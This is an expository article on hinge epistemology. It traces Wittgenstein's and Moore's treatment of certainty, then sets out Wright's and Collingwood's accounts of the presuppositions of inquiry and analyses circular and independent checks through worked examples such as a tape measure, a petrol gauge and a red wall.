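# Hinge epistemology: which presuppositions of inquiry can be checked and which must be taken for granted

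## Wittgenstein's hinges and the sceptical problem behind them

Hinge epistemology is a family of theories about knowledge and justified belief that start from the idea that nobody can ask a question, or doubt an answer, without taking something else for granted. When a doctor reads a thermometer to find out whether her patient has a fever, she does not wonder whether her eyes work or whether there is a patient in the bed. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) compared what we take for granted in this way to the hinges of a door, which have to stay still if the door is to move. He made the comparison in notes he wrote in the last year and a half of his life. His literary executors published them in 1969 as *On Certainty*.

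The doctor could check some of what she takes for granted. She could put the thermometer in melting ice, or ask a colleague to read the scale. It is much less clear how she could find out whether there is a physical world, since anything she did would involve handling some part of it. We can therefore ask both what an inquirer must take for granted and which of those things someone could investigate without relying on them.

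### Moore's truisms

Wittgenstein was responding to G. E. Moore, an older Cambridge philosopher. In *A Defence of Common Sense*, Moore (1925) listed propositions so obvious that he half apologised for stating them. They included that he has a living human body, that it was once much smaller and has never been far from the surface of the earth, that there have been many other human beings, and that the earth had existed for many years before his body was born. Moore held that he knew all this with certainty, and that very many other people know the corresponding things about themselves.

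Some philosophers had rejected Moore's truisms by denying that matter, space or time is real. Others held that the truisms may well be true but that no human being has ever known them for certain. This second view looks more modest, but Moore thought it was worse, because a philosopher who says that none of "us" knows of the existence of other people has already asserted that there are other people. When pressed on whether he knew his truisms or merely believed them, though, Moore could say little more than that it seemed to him that he knew. He must once have had evidence that the earth is old, but he could no longer say what it was, and he thought everyone was in the same "strange position".

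Fourteen years later, Moore gave his famous proof in a lecture to the British Academy, *Proof of an External World* (1939). The lecture opens with Immanuel Kant's complaint that it is a scandal to philosophy that we must accept the existence of things outside us on faith. In reply, Moore held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", held up the other and said "and here is another", and concluded that external things exist. He insisted that the proof was perfectly rigorous, and pointed out that if someone doubts that a page contains three misprints, we settle the matter by putting a finger on each of them, and nobody objects to that method.

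Most readers still feel cheated, and Moore thought this was because they want him to prove the premise that here is a hand. He did not believe he could. Something like a proof is possible in special cases. For example, a member of the audience who suspected that one of the hands was artificial could come up and press it. But a general proof would have to show, among other things, that Moore was not dreaming. He said he had conclusive evidence that he was awake, but he could not say what all of it was. He concluded that he could know things he could not prove.

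Moore's example of an artificial hand matters more than he suggested, because it shows that "here is a hand" can be checked in an ordinary way against one doubt but not in any obvious way against another. Pressing the hand rules out that it is made of wax, but not that you are dreaming, since you could dream of pressing it.

Moore had seen a further difficulty but kept it out of the lecture. *Moore's Fourth Condition* (Doulas, 2026) draws on unpublished Cambridge lecture notes from 1938–39, in which Moore distinguished two ways of begging the question. The unimportant way is to use a premise identical with the conclusion, and the important way is to use a premise one knows only because one already knows the conclusion. Critics later accused Moore's proof from his hands of the second. Moore could not turn the distinction into a workable rule. Requiring independent knowledge of the premises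 seemed to him to rule out good everyday proofs and still miss what is wrong with circular ones. He left the problem there: "This question is what I can't answer". Doulas also argues that the proof was aimed at a kind of idealism, and that the many readers who treat it as an answer to radical scepticism have misread it. That may be right about Moore's intentions, but the later debate has been mostly about scepticism.

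### Evidence, warrant and the sceptic

Evidence for a claim is something that bears on whether the claim is true, such as a footprint, a thermometer reading or the way a wall looks. Warrant is whatever makes it rational to accept a claim, whether or not that is evidence. The British philosopher Crispin Wright argues in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014) that some warrant for accepting a proposition consists neither in evidence for it nor in an achievement such as seeing or remembering that it is so. Philosophers dispute whether such warrant exists, but the distinction is useful because saying that we have no evidence for a claim is different from saying that we have no right to rely on it.

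A philosophical sceptic argues that we lack warrant for a whole region of belief, such as beliefs about the physical world or the past. Wright separates two patterns of sceptical argument. The Cartesian pattern, named after René Descartes, uses a situation that the person in it could not detect. If I were having a vivid and consistent dream, everything would look to me as it does now. I might also be dreaming any test I ran to find out whether I was awake, so its result could not settle the question. If my warrant for "here is a hand" depends on having some warrant for thinking that I am awake, I seem to have neither.

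The Humean pattern, named after David Hume, shows that a method of inquiry can be supported only by itself, and it does so without supposing that we might be dreaming. We expect bread to nourish us tomorrow because it always has, and that reasoning is good only if nature is broadly uniform. If asked why we think nature is uniform, we point to its record so far, which relies on the same reasoning.

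Neither argument relies on an unusual standard. Careful people in laboratories and law courts routinely ask what a test takes for granted and whether those assumptions are sound. The sceptic keeps asking these questions after others have stopped.

### The notes of 1949 to 1951

In July 1949 Wittgenstein sailed to America to stay with a former pupil, Norman Malcolm, who taught at Cornell University and had been corresponding with Moore about these papers. Wittgenstein and Malcolm spent much of the visit discussing them. Wittgenstein came home ill, and that November a doctor diagnosed prostate cancer. The hormone treatment left him feeling unable to think, and he wrote nothing between the end of September 1950 and early March 1951. When the treatment stopped, he started writing again. He wrote the remarks that introduce the image of the hinges, §§341–343, between 10 and 21 March 1951. The last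 entry is dated 27 April, two days before he died.

According to P. M. S. Hacker, who re-edited and retranslated Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (2025), Wittgenstein did not mark off the remarks on certainty in his notebooks as a separate topic. Elizabeth Anscombe, one of his executors, had said that he did in her preface to the 1969 first edition, where she described the book as a single sustained treatment. Anscombe selected the remarks, and she left out passages on certainty about other people's minds that Wittgenstein had written in the same weeks, some in the middle of the same run of pages. The only notes he reworked from the period were some on colour, so the remarks on certainty are an unrevised first draft by a dying man who was arguing with himself. He used the word "hinge" only a handful of times and never defined it, so anyone who builds a theory on the text has to add a good deal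 to it.

### The door and its hinges

Wittgenstein begins by telling Moore that if he does know there is a hand here, "we'll grant you all the rest". The word "know" troubles him because people who claim to know something can usually be asked how they know, and their answer is supposed to be more certain than the claim. In the same opening remark, he points out the difficulty that any proposition can be derived from others, but those others "may be no more certain" than the proposition itself. At §250 he applies this to his hands. In normal circumstances, my having two hands is as certain as anything I could offer as evidence for it, so the sight of them does not serve as evidence.

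We can still sometimes check whether there is a hand. Wittgenstein notes at §3 that when someone really is unsure whether there is a hand over there, we can tell him to look closer, and that the possibility of making sure in this way is part of such talk. He and Moore agree on this point.

In §163, written in 1950, Wittgenstein makes the general point that whenever we test anything, we already presuppose something that we are not testing. Historians check the story of Napoleon, for example, but not whether every report about him rests on forgery or on some deception of the senses. Wittgenstein then asks whether to say that an experiment presupposes the truth of the proposition that the apparatus is really there, and leaves the question open.

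Wittgenstein returns to the example of experiments in §337. Someone doing an experiment may have plenty of doubts, but he does not doubt that the apparatus in front of him exists. Someone doing a sum does not suspect that the figures are changing places on the paper, and he relies on his memory throughout. Wittgenstein cautions that although an experimenter must leave some things undoubted, it does not follow that he has taken a set of presuppositions on trust, as if he had reviewed them and decided to accept them.

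The hinges appear a few remarks later, at §341, where Wittgenstein says that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions being "exempt from doubt", like hinges on which they turn. At §342 he says that it belongs to the logic of scientific investigation that certain things are "in deed not doubted". The two-word spelling in the English brings out that the exemption shows in what investigators do. At §343 he denies that we leave some things unexamined for lack of time, and so put up with assumptions we would rather have tested: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put."

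Philosophers disagree about how much follows from that last remark. Coliva (2020), in *In Quest of a Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology*, takes it to mean that holding some things fixed is part of what makes an activity an inquiry, just as keeping to certain rules is part of playing chess. On her reading, we could not get rid of hinges by working harder. She uses the passage against Wright, who argues that we may rightly rely on certain presuppositions because the inquiries that need them are valuable to us and any attempt to justify them would rest on further presuppositions no more secure. To Coliva, this looks like resigned acceptance of assumptions, which §343 rejects. Hers seems the better reading of the passage, though that does not show that Wright's view is false.

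The remarks do not refute the sceptic by themselves. A sceptic could accept §163 and use it as the first premise of the Humean argument: every test leaves something untested, so no test is as good as we think. Wittgenstein rejects that conclusion. On what Coliva describes as the most widespread interpretation, he holds that a doubt needs a reason just as a belief does, and that there can be reasons for or against anything only once the hinges are in place. There could therefore be no reason to doubt the hinges themselves. The obvious objection is that having no reason to doubt something is not the same as having a reason to accept it. Most of the later theories try to deal with that objection.

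### Hands, names and the moon

The hinge image is harder to use because Wittgenstein's examples vary so much. Wright calls them "a mixed bag". Besides the hands, they include the proposition that the earth has existed for a very long time, which geologists take for granted when they work out exactly how long. Wittgenstein repeatedly mentions 12 × 12 = 144, and at §655 he describes a mathematical proposition as a hinge on which a dispute can turn. Other examples are that his name is "L.W." and that he has never been on the moon, or at the north pole in one manuscript variant. In 1950 everyone could be certain of never having been on the moon, but that is no longer true of everyone. He also considers whether he can doubt that he has a brain. At §4 he says that everything supports it and nothing counts against it, yet one can imagine surgeons opening his skull and finding it empty.

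These examples differ in subject and in how someone might investigate them. Geologists can study the age of the earth, and a surgeon can find a brain. A man can look up his name in a register, but if he seriously doubted it, he might wonder why he should believe the register. It is hard to see how anyone could investigate 12 × 12 = 144 except by multiplying again.

They also stand fast for different reasons. Some are things a method needs. If I doubt that my eyes work, I can no longer settle the colour of a wall by looking at it. Philosophers call a condition of roughly this sort a presupposition of an inquiry. Wright points out that the examples of Wittgenstein's name and the moon do not fit this description. No ordinary method of inquiry depends on Wittgenstein's having stayed on the earth. But if he turned out to be wrong about that, he would have to explain how he had made the journey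 without remembering it, and how everyone had kept the technology secret, or whether they were keeping it only from him. Such an error would cast doubt on large parts of his life without showing which faculty or instrument was at fault. So "hinge" is the broader word, for whatever stands fast and so lets us raise other questions, and not every hinge is a presupposition of some method.

### How the name came to cover a family

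The publisher of Coliva's *Wittgenstein Rehinged* credits her with coining the term "hinge epistemology". The term appears in the subtitle of her 2015 book *Extended Rationality*, and in April 2016 it was the title of a special issue of the *International Journal for the Study of Skepticism*. *Introduction Hinge Epistemology* (2016) lists three groups of papers, one of which attacks the notion of a hinge certainty, so the label never implied agreement. *Hinge epistemology* (2016), a book by Coliva and Moyal-Sharrock, starts by asking whether hinges are propositions with a special kind of justification that does not come from evidence, whether they are things we know, or whether they are ways of acting that philosophers have mistaken for known propositions.

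Each of these options has defenders. Wright holds that we can have warrant for some hinges without evidence. Michael Williams thinks that it is reasonable to hold hinges fast and that they may even amount to knowledge, though what counts as a hinge depends on the context. Coliva counts him as a hinge epistemologist, but reports that in conversation he has resisted the label, "for reasons that largely evade me". She reads Wittgenstein as saying that hinges are neither justified nor unjustified, because they behave like rules that make justification possible. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock goes further and denies that hinges are propositions at all, because a rule is neither true nor false. Pritchard disagrees with her, and they give this disagreement as a reason for writing *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* (2024) together.

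Nearly all of these disputes are about whether hinges are true or false, whether anyone knows them, and what, if anything, justifies them. Whether a person could check a given hinge, and what that check would rely on, are separate questions, and we can make a lot of progress on them before taking sides.

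## What it is for an inquiry to presuppose something

An inquiry, which Wright calls a cognitive project, is a question together with a procedure that someone might competently carry out to answer it. Because the procedure is part of the inquiry, two people can ask the same question and conduct different inquiries. In Wright's example, I can find out what the weather is like today by looking outside or, in a room without windows, by reading the forecast in yesterday's newspaper. I rely on my eyes in both cases, but I rely on the forecasters only if I read the newspaper.

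Wright first defined a presupposition in his half of Wright and Davies (2004), *On Epistemic Entitlement*. A proposition is a presupposition of an inquiry if doubting it in advance would rationally commit you to doubting the inquiry's competence (whether its method works) or its significance (whether its result means anything). In 2014 he revised the definition to any condition that meets this test: doubting it would rationally require doubting the method or the significance of the result, whatever the result might be. He also renamed presuppositions "authenticity-conditions", because he thought it an open question whether people really presuppose such things in ordinary life. The older word is easier to use, provided we don't take it to settle that question.

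Both definitions are about doubt, and neither requires the inquirer to have an opinion about what her inquiry presupposes. A child counting the books on a shelf has probably never considered whether books can vanish while nobody is looking. Her count still presupposes that they don't, because if she began to wonder about it, she could no longer rationally rely on her total, though she might rely on it anyway.

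### Why the result must not matter

The definition fails without the words "whatever that result might be". Suppose a library list gives 31 books for my shelf, and I trust the list. I count the books and get 26. Since I already doubted that there were 26, I reasonably suspect that I miscounted. If doubting a proposition only had to give me reason to doubt the result I actually got, "there are 26 books on the shelf" would be a presupposition of the count that produced it. Any inquiry could then turn out to presuppose its own answer, and the charge of circularity would be uninteresting because it would be true of every inquiry.

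The extra clause rules this out. If I had counted 31, my doubt about 26 would have given me no reason to distrust the count, whereas a doubt about my eyesight would have undermined either total. The phrase "in advance" in the earlier definition does not quite rule it out, because I held my opinion about the library list before I started counting, and it gave me a reason to distrust the count only when I reached 26.

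Read strictly, the clause seems to exclude one of Wright's own examples. He says that anyone who identifies zebras in a zoo by sight relies on their not being cleverly disguised mules. But if I suspect the keepers of painting stripes on mules, and then look into the pen and see giraffes, my suspicion turns out to be wrong without discrediting what I see. The presupposition needs a more general wording, and Wright had already given one in 2004, namely that nobody has disguised the things I am looking at to conceal what they are. A doubt about that would discredit the result whatever animals I seemed to see.

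### Counting 26 books

The number 26 comes from Wright, who imagines counting the books on a shelf in his office. At first sight, he says, his warrant for the answer can be no stronger than his grounds for confidence that he counted correctly, that his senses and memory were working, and that no books popped in or out of existence unnoticed.

We can easily add to his list. He has to remember both the running total and his place. The light has to be good enough for him to tell one dark spine from the next, and no thin volume can have slipped behind the others. He has to say the numerals in the right order. Counting each thing once, in any order, has to give the number of things. His concept of a book has to be definite enough to settle whether a pamphlet is a book, and whether two works bound together count as two. He has to be awake, and there have to be books, or physical objects of any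 sort.

Wright did nothing to confirm any of this before he counted. He saw that the lack of confirmation could lead to a sceptical paradox of its own, and his theory of entitlement, the right to trust without evidence, is partly a reply to that paradox.

### Premises, causes, consequences and sentences

Someone who counts books presupposes that their eyes are working, because otherwise the count would not be evidence of how many books there are. This presupposition is not an unstated premise in their reasoning. Wright argues for the same distinction in the case of induction, where we reason from observed cases to a general rule. Suppose we conclude that all swans are white because every swan we have seen is white. Adding the premise that nature contains many regularities would not make the conclusion follow, because the colour of swans may not be one of them (Australia has black swans).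 On Wright's account, the belief in regularities instead provides an "informational setting" in which the observed swans count in favour of the conclusion at all.

An inquiry can causally depend on something without presupposing it. If Wright counts the books by electric light, a power station has to be running. Suppose he hears that it has shut down, yet his lamp is still burning brightly. He may wonder where the current is coming from, but he has no reason to recount the books. If he doubted that the light was good enough to see by, however, he could not keep his total. Some causal conditions, such as having working eyes, are also presuppositions, but they count as presuppositions because he could not doubt them and keep his total.

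A presupposition of an inquiry is not the same as a logical consequence of its answer. If there are 26 books on the shelf, the number of books is even, but counting them does not presuppose an even number, since someone who doubted that the number was even could still accept a count of 25. When I look to see whether a wall is red, I presuppose that my eyes are working, but "my eyes are working" does not follow from "that wall is red", since the wall could be red while I was blind. Some propositions are both presuppositions and consequences. "There is a material world" follows from "here is a hand", and Wright also treats it as something we rely on when we take the look of a hand as evidence of a hand. These cases tempt people to argue as Moore did, from the result of looking back to what the looking relied on.

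Linguists also use the word "presupposition", for part of what a sentence means. ICAR's *Presupposition* defines it as the part that survives when you negate the sentence or turn it into a question. "Peter no longer smokes", "Peter has not stopped smoking" and "Has Peter stopped smoking?" all convey that Peter used to smoke. Similarly, "How many books are on the shelf?" conveys that there is a shelf, whoever asks it and however they find the answer. It doesn't convey that the inquirer can see, since a blind person could ask the same question and answer it by touch.

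### Collingwood on questions that arise

The Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943) published a theory of presuppositions in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), about a decade before Wittgenstein wrote his notes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006), he held that a question arises only if we suppose something. To ask "What is that thing for?" you must suppose that it is for something.

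These suppositions come in chains. Ketner (1973), in *An Emendation of R. G. Collingwood's Doctrine of Absolute Presuppositions*, shows this with an example close to one of Collingwood's. An archaeologist who asks whether a mark means "man" supposes that the mark means something. That supposition answers an earlier question, whether the mark belongs to a piece of writing, and to ask this she must suppose that she is looking at writing.

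Collingwood called a presupposition relative if it also answers some question, and absolute if it never does. Doctors of his day gave aspirin on the assumption that it would make the patient sweat, which is a relative presupposition because research could show it to be false. They also made the absolute presupposition that a cause is something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent something else. Collingwood thought that nobody could question this notion of cause and go on practising medicine. D'Oro reads absolute presuppositions as hinges and draws a similar contrast using measurement (*Why Epistemic Pluralism Does not Entail Relativism*, 2018). We can check whether a measuring tape is accurate, but D'Oro thinks Collingwood would have refused to answer yes or no if asked whether the foot is accurate as a unit.

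Collingwood concluded from this that it is nonsense to ask whether an absolute presupposition is true or what evidence there is for it. Martin reconstructs his argument in *Collingwood and Logical Positivism*. To verify a claim is to establish some facts and then reason from them according to certain principles, so any attempt to verify a basic principle of the inquiry will already use that principle. Martin adds that such principles could in theory be true or false, but nobody can establish which.

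The argument supports Martin's version but nothing stronger. Even if chemists cannot test the uniformity of nature by doing chemistry, it could still be true or false, and another inquiry might be able to test it. *Between ontological hubris and epistemic humility*, a defence of Collingwood, says that absolute presuppositions never serve as answers within the inquiry they make possible. Given that qualification, a proposition could be absolute in one inquiry and an open question in another, so we would have to ask of each one whether some independent inquiry could test it.

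Collingwood and Wright also differ on how presupposing relates to belief. Collingwood thought that we can suppose something without believing it. If I pay you and ask for a receipt, my request rests on the supposition that you might act dishonestly, but you need not feel insulted, because you know that I may not believe it of you. He also thought that people can argue profitably from suppositions they know to be false. Ketner thinks Collingwood was wrong to separate supposing from believing so sharply, and argues that absolute presuppositions are beliefs that function in a special way. On Wright's definition, a known falsehood could not be a presupposition. I can ask how many books there are while suspecting that my eyes are failing, but I can't rationally believe the number I get by looking. Collingwood was mostly interested in what it takes for a question to arise, and Wright in what it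 takes to accept an answer. Wright's definition is more useful here, since people check things in order to know whether to accept an answer.

### This occasion and every occasion

When Wright counts his books, he presupposes that his eyes are working now, but not that they worked last year. Other presuppositions are common to many inquiries, and in 2014 he gave four examples. When we generalise from a sample, we presuppose that nature is fairly uniform. When we judge what people think or feel from what they say and do, we presuppose that they have mental states that show in their behaviour. Looking and listening depend on there being a material world that normally shows itself in experience. Memories and fossils are evidence of the past only if the world did not begin five minutes ago with misleading traces of a longer history, a possibility that Bertrand Russell raised in 1921.

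In his 2004 paper, Wright distinguished hinges from the presuppositions of single inquiries. Hinges, as philosophers usually understand the term, were standing certainties that people carry from one situation to another, and "my eyes are functioning properly now" was not one of them. He later arrived at hinges by generalising from the presuppositions of single inquiries, an approach he thought fit most of Wittgenstein's examples better. The two sorts differ in how much a doubt undermines. Doubting my eyes this morning undermines this morning's count but not yesterday's, while doubting that the world is more than five minutes old undermines every count I remember making.

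Establishing a general presupposition, such as that eyesight is reliable, does not establish the particular ones. As Wright points out, I could be right that the world is generally open to my senses and still wonder whether I am dreaming at this moment. A particular presupposition can also hold when the general one is false. A man with intermittent double vision, for example, may be seeing perfectly well today.

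### The kinds of presupposition

In 2004 Wright sorted the presuppositions of particular inquiries under three broad headings: the inquirer's faculties, the circumstances, and the concepts used to frame the question. His 2014 list adds instruments, theory and principles of inference, and ends with "and so on". What exists seems to need a heading of its own, because the claim that there is a material world is not about anyone's eyes, the lighting or a principle of inference. The table applies the resulting seven kinds to the book count and to another of Wright's examples, a search for planets around a distant star with a radio telescope. Wright mentions the telescope and the theory of radiation, and most of the other entries for the star are similar illustrations added here.

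| What the presupposition is about | Counting books on a shelf | Looking for planets around a star |
|---|---|---|
| Faculties | Eyes and memory work during the count | The astronomer reads and remembers the data correctly |
| Instruments | None, unless the counter wears glasses | The radio telescope is functioning |
| Circumstances | The light is good and no book is hidden | No nearby transmitter is interfering |
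| Theory | Books do not merge or vanish | The theory of electromagnetic radiation is correct |
| Inference | Counting each thing once gives the number of things | The reasoning from signal to planet is sound |
| Concepts | "Book" is definite enough to count by | "Planet" is definite enough to search by |
| What exists | There are physical objects | There are physical objects beyond the earth |

The boundaries are not sharp. Glasses are an instrument, but a person who has worn them since childhood may think of them as part of her eyesight, and a steel tape measure that has expanded in the heat is a problem with both the instrument and the circumstances. This does little harm, because the classification is meant to group presuppositions that we would have to investigate in similar ways.

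"I am called L.W." does not fit neatly into the table. It can be a presupposition of an inquiry, for example when Wittgenstein checks whether he has any post by looking for letters addressed to L.W. Doubting it should then only prevent him from finding out whether he has post. But at §490 he makes the much stronger claim that if he began to doubt it, there would be no judgement he could be certain of. Wright's explanation, as with the moon, is that the doubt would spread. Wittgenstein would have to ask whether he misremembers what everyone has always called him or whether they have been deceiving him, and either answer would discredit beliefs that have nothing to do with names.

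Glock (2016), in *Philosophy rehinged?*, argues that hinges are basic in a way that cannot be reduced to any other way a proposition can be fundamental. A personal certainty, such as Wittgenstein's certainty about his own name, stands fast because of everything else he believes, and someone with a different name doesn't need it.

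## What makes an investigation independent

A carpenter who measures a board presupposes that her tape measure is accurate. If she begins to doubt it, she could measure the board again with the same tape and see whether she gets the same number. She could borrow a colleague's tape, though she knows no more about that one than about her own. Or she could check her tape against a steel bar of certified length at a workshop.

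Only the steel bar gives her an independent check, meaning a test that does not rely on the presupposition she is testing and whose own presuppositions are more secure. Measuring the board again is a circular check, because it relies on the tape she doubts. Borrowing a tape could start a regress of checks, because the borrowed tape needs checking as much as hers does, and so does any third tape she uses to check it.

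Whether a check is circular depends on which doubt it is meant to settle. If the carpenter only suspected that she had misread the tape, measuring again would be a good test, just as pressing Moore's hand is a good test of whether it is made of wax.

### The tape measure in numbers

Suppose the carpenter thinks there is a 0.8 probability that her tape is accurate. An accurate tape has a 0.95 probability of agreeing with the steel bar, rather than 1, because she might lay it down carelessly. An inaccurate one still has a 0.1 probability of agreeing, because its fault may be too small to notice.

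Of 100 carpenters in her position, 80 would have accurate tapes, and 76 of those tapes would agree with the bar. The other 20 would have inaccurate tapes, two of which would also agree with it. So 78 carpenters would see agreement, and 76 of them would have accurate tapes, which makes the probability of accuracy 76/78, or about 0.97. Of the 22 who would see disagreement, only four would have accurate tapes, so the probability drops to about 0.18.

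If all 100 carpenters instead measure a board twice with their own tapes, and read them carefully, each gets the same number twice, including the 20 whose tapes are wrong. The two readings agree whether or not a tape is accurate, so the probability that it is accurate stays at 0.8, no matter how many times they measure.

### Roxanne's petrol gauge

Few people would be reassured by checking a tape measure against itself, but circular checks are not always so obvious. *Tell Me You Love Me* (Titelbaum, 2010) examines an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne's petrol gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think that it is or that it isn't. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the reading matches the tank. She does this every day for weeks without ever dipping a stick into the tank. She then infers from this record of matches that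 the gauge is reliable, a kind of reasoning philosophers call bootstrapping.

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. By that standard, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank are justified because the gauge is in fact reliable, and her conclusion that the gauge is reliable seems to be justified too.

Blaming Roxanne's final generalisation doesn't help. Titelbaum points out that if she already knew the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she would need only one reading and no generalisation. The generalisation would also be strong if she had warrant for believing in ten matches, and she could hardly go on wondering whether the gauge was reliable. Barnett calculates in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013) that a gauge pointing at random to one of five levels would have roughly a one in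 ten million chance of being right ten days running.

Barnett thinks she went wrong when she believed the first reading. Her confidence in a reading should equal what he calls the gauge's expected reliability, which is the average of the levels of reliability it might have, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the gauge only shows whether the tank is more than half full, and she thinks it equally likely to be right every time or half the time. Its expected reliability is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75.

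If she gives each reading a confidence of 0.75, she cannot use bootstrapping to learn whether the gauge is perfect. That is the confidence she should have if there is an even chance that all her readings are right and an even chance that about half of them are. The chance that the gauge is perfect stays at 0.5 however many readings she records, as the carpenter's stayed at 0.8. She could give every reading more than 0.75 only by assuming that the gauge is more likely to be perfect than not, and whether it is perfect is what she wanted to find out.

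Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. Any theory permits bootstrapping, he said, if it lets a source give us warrant before we have warrant for thinking that source reliable. He called the result "easy knowledge". In an example from McBride's *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2017), Cohen's son asks whether the red table might really be a white one with red lights shining on it. Cohen could answer that the table looks red, so it must be red, and therefore it isn't a white table under red lights. This seems much too easy. Cohen later changed the story to rule out the possibility that the answer fails only because the son doubts its premise. In the later version, which McBride discusses in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, the son has no doubts and is merely curious how his father knows, but the answer still doesn't explain how.

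The obvious remedy is to require warrant for a source's reliability before anyone relies on it. James Van Cleve objected that any theory strict enough to prevent bootstrapping will lead to scepticism. If the prior warrant comes from the same source, the reasoning is circular, and if it comes from another source, a regress begins. In *Proper bootstrapping* (2013), Douven and Kelp argue that a blanket ban on bootstrapping goes too far, and that modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism.

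### Investigations that cannot fail

Titelbaum thinks that Roxanne's procedure is suspect because she had nothing to lose. Before she first looked at the gauge, she could have predicted that she would record a match every day. He calls an investigation of a proposition "no-lose" when it meets three conditions:

- the inquirer has no warrant for the proposition beforehand;
- she knows that she will not end up with warrant for its negation;
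- she knows that if the proposition is true, she will end up with warrant for it.

He holds that a correct theory of warrant will not allow such investigations, except in a few odd cases involving memory loss and the like.

His own example is a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The jester is a ladies' man, and all the tales he tells are true. The king still hasn't learned whether the rumor is true, because he had arranged to hear such tales either way.

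The arithmetic in the tape example supports Titelbaum. Before the carpenter uses the steel bar, she has a 0.78 chance of seeing agreement, which would raise her confidence to 0.97, and a 0.22 chance of seeing disagreement, which would lower it to 0.18. The average of those two values, weighted by their chances, is 0.8, her starting confidence. The same is true of any test whose result she can recognise, so a test can raise her confidence only if it could also lower it.

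Reliabilists can avoid this problem by appealing to the words "whose result she can recognise", because on their theory Roxanne would lack warrant if her gauge were faulty, but she could not notice this. Titelbaum therefore considers what a theory would have to say to rule out no-lose investigations. It could hold that nobody has warrant for anything. It could reject closure, the principle that whoever has warrant for a proposition has warrant for what they know follows from it. It could hold, with Wright, that we all have warrant from the start for relying on basic processes such as perception. Or it could hold that a person who lacks warrant is always in a position to tell. He suspects these are the only options.

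Vogel had already raised a counterexample to this kind of diagnosis. Whatever process leads me to believe that I am conscious could never lead me to believe that I am not, yet it seems perfectly reliable. Titelbaum replies that the case does not meet his definition, because there is no earlier time at which I am investigating whether I am conscious and lack warrant for believing that I am. The reply seems right, but it matters for hinges because it implies that being unable to reach the opposite result counts against an investigation only if the question was open when the investigation began.

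### Closure and transmission

Rejecting closure is a drastic way to stop Cohen's reply to his son, and Wright thinks it is unnecessary. In *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference* (2003), he distinguishes closure from transmission. Closure requires only that a person with warrant for the premises of a valid argument also has some warrant for its conclusion. Transmission requires that the argument itself can supply that warrant, perhaps giving her a first reason to accept the conclusion.

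One of his examples concerns identical twins, Jessica and Jocelyn, whom you know well but have trouble telling apart. A girl who looks just like Jessica walks towards you. If she is Jessica, she is not Jocelyn. But you can't identify her as Jessica by her looks and then conclude that she isn't Jocelyn, because Jocelyn looks the same. You need some reason to rule out Jocelyn before you can take the girl's looks as evidence that she is Jessica. If you know that Jocelyn is abroad, for example, you have warrant for both propositions, as closure requires, but your warrant for "not Jocelyn" did not come from the argument.

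Wright treats the zebras in the zoo the same way. Fred Dretske, who introduced the example, took it to show that closure fails, because we have warrant for thinking that the animals are zebras but none for thinking that they are not disguised mules. Wright replies that nobody thinking clearly could believe both. They would be claiming warrant from a casual look while admitting that they are not entitled to assume conditions are suitable for getting warrant that way.

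Transmission also depends on who is looking and what they already know. A friend who can tell the twins apart at a glance does not need to rule out Jocelyn first. In *Replies Part IV* (2012), Wright notes that the zebra argument would transmit warrant if it were based on a DNA analysis of the animals. Even casual looking would be enough if the visitor knew that the zoo often disguised its animals but that its owner, who loved anything resembling a horse, would never allow horse-like animals to be disguised. The animals' stripes would then be good evidence that they were not painted mules.

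"My eyes are working" does not follow from "that wall is red", so neither principle applies to a single look. Someone who wanted to use what they see to argue that their eyesight is good would have to compile a record of successes, as Roxanne did.

### White's red wall

Cohen's imagined reply to his son seems bad, and White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, used probability theory to argue that it is. His target is dogmatism, a theory of perception defended by James Pryor. According to Pryor, if it looks to you as if there is a hand in front of you, that experience gives you some warrant for believing that there is. You must have no reason to suspect a trick, but you don't need independent warrant for believing that there isn't one.

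The argument works equally well with a wall. Suppose there are three possibilities before you look. The wall is certain to look red in two of them and certain not to in the third.

| Possibility | Probability before looking | Would it look red? | Probability after it looks red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wall | 0.50 | Yes | 0.91 |
| White wall in red light | 0.05 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Another colour in ordinary light | 0.45 | No | 0 |

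When the wall looks red, you can cross out the bottom row. The two remaining possibilities had a combined probability of 0.55, so the probability that the wall is red rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. But a white wall in red light would also look red, so the probability of that rises too, from 0.05 to about 0.09. The probability that the wall is *not* a white wall in red light has therefore fallen from 0.95 to about 0.91.

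Closure survives this, because "not a white wall in red light" is still at least as probable as "red". But looking at the wall has made you less confident that it isn't a white wall in red light, so it is hard to see how looking could have given you your warrant for believing that. "Red" also can't end up more probable than "not a white wall in red light", which is now less probable than it was before you looked. So you can become confident that the wall is red only if you were already confident that it was not a white wall in red light. If you had started with a probability of 0.4 for the red-light hypothesis and a total of 0.1 for the other colours, "red" would have risen only from 0.5 to about 0.56.

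Evidence can support a claim and still count against something that follows from it. The course handout *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) explains that evidence for a claim is not always evidence for its consequences. For example, learning that it is raining makes the claim "it is raining and my brother is in Peru" more probable, because it settles the first half. But it does not make it more probable that my brother is in Peru.

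In another of White's cases, somebody draws one of three cards at random while you sleep. Depending on the card, they leave your hands alone, replace them with perfect fakes, or cut them off and leave the stumps. When you wake up and see what looks like a hand, the chance that you do not have fake hands falls from two in three to one in two.

In *Replies Part IV*, Wright warns against treating this drop in probability as the reason why warrant fails to transmit. Suppose you pick one of 21 face-down cards. Five are red, and only one of those five is an ace. The chance that you have not picked the red ace is 20/21, but it falls to 4/5 when you learn that your card is red. Yet someone who had known nothing about the cards would have gained a first reason to think that your card was not the red ace by learning that it was one of five red cards, only one of them an ace. So information can supply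 a reason for a conclusion even when it replaces a stronger reason.

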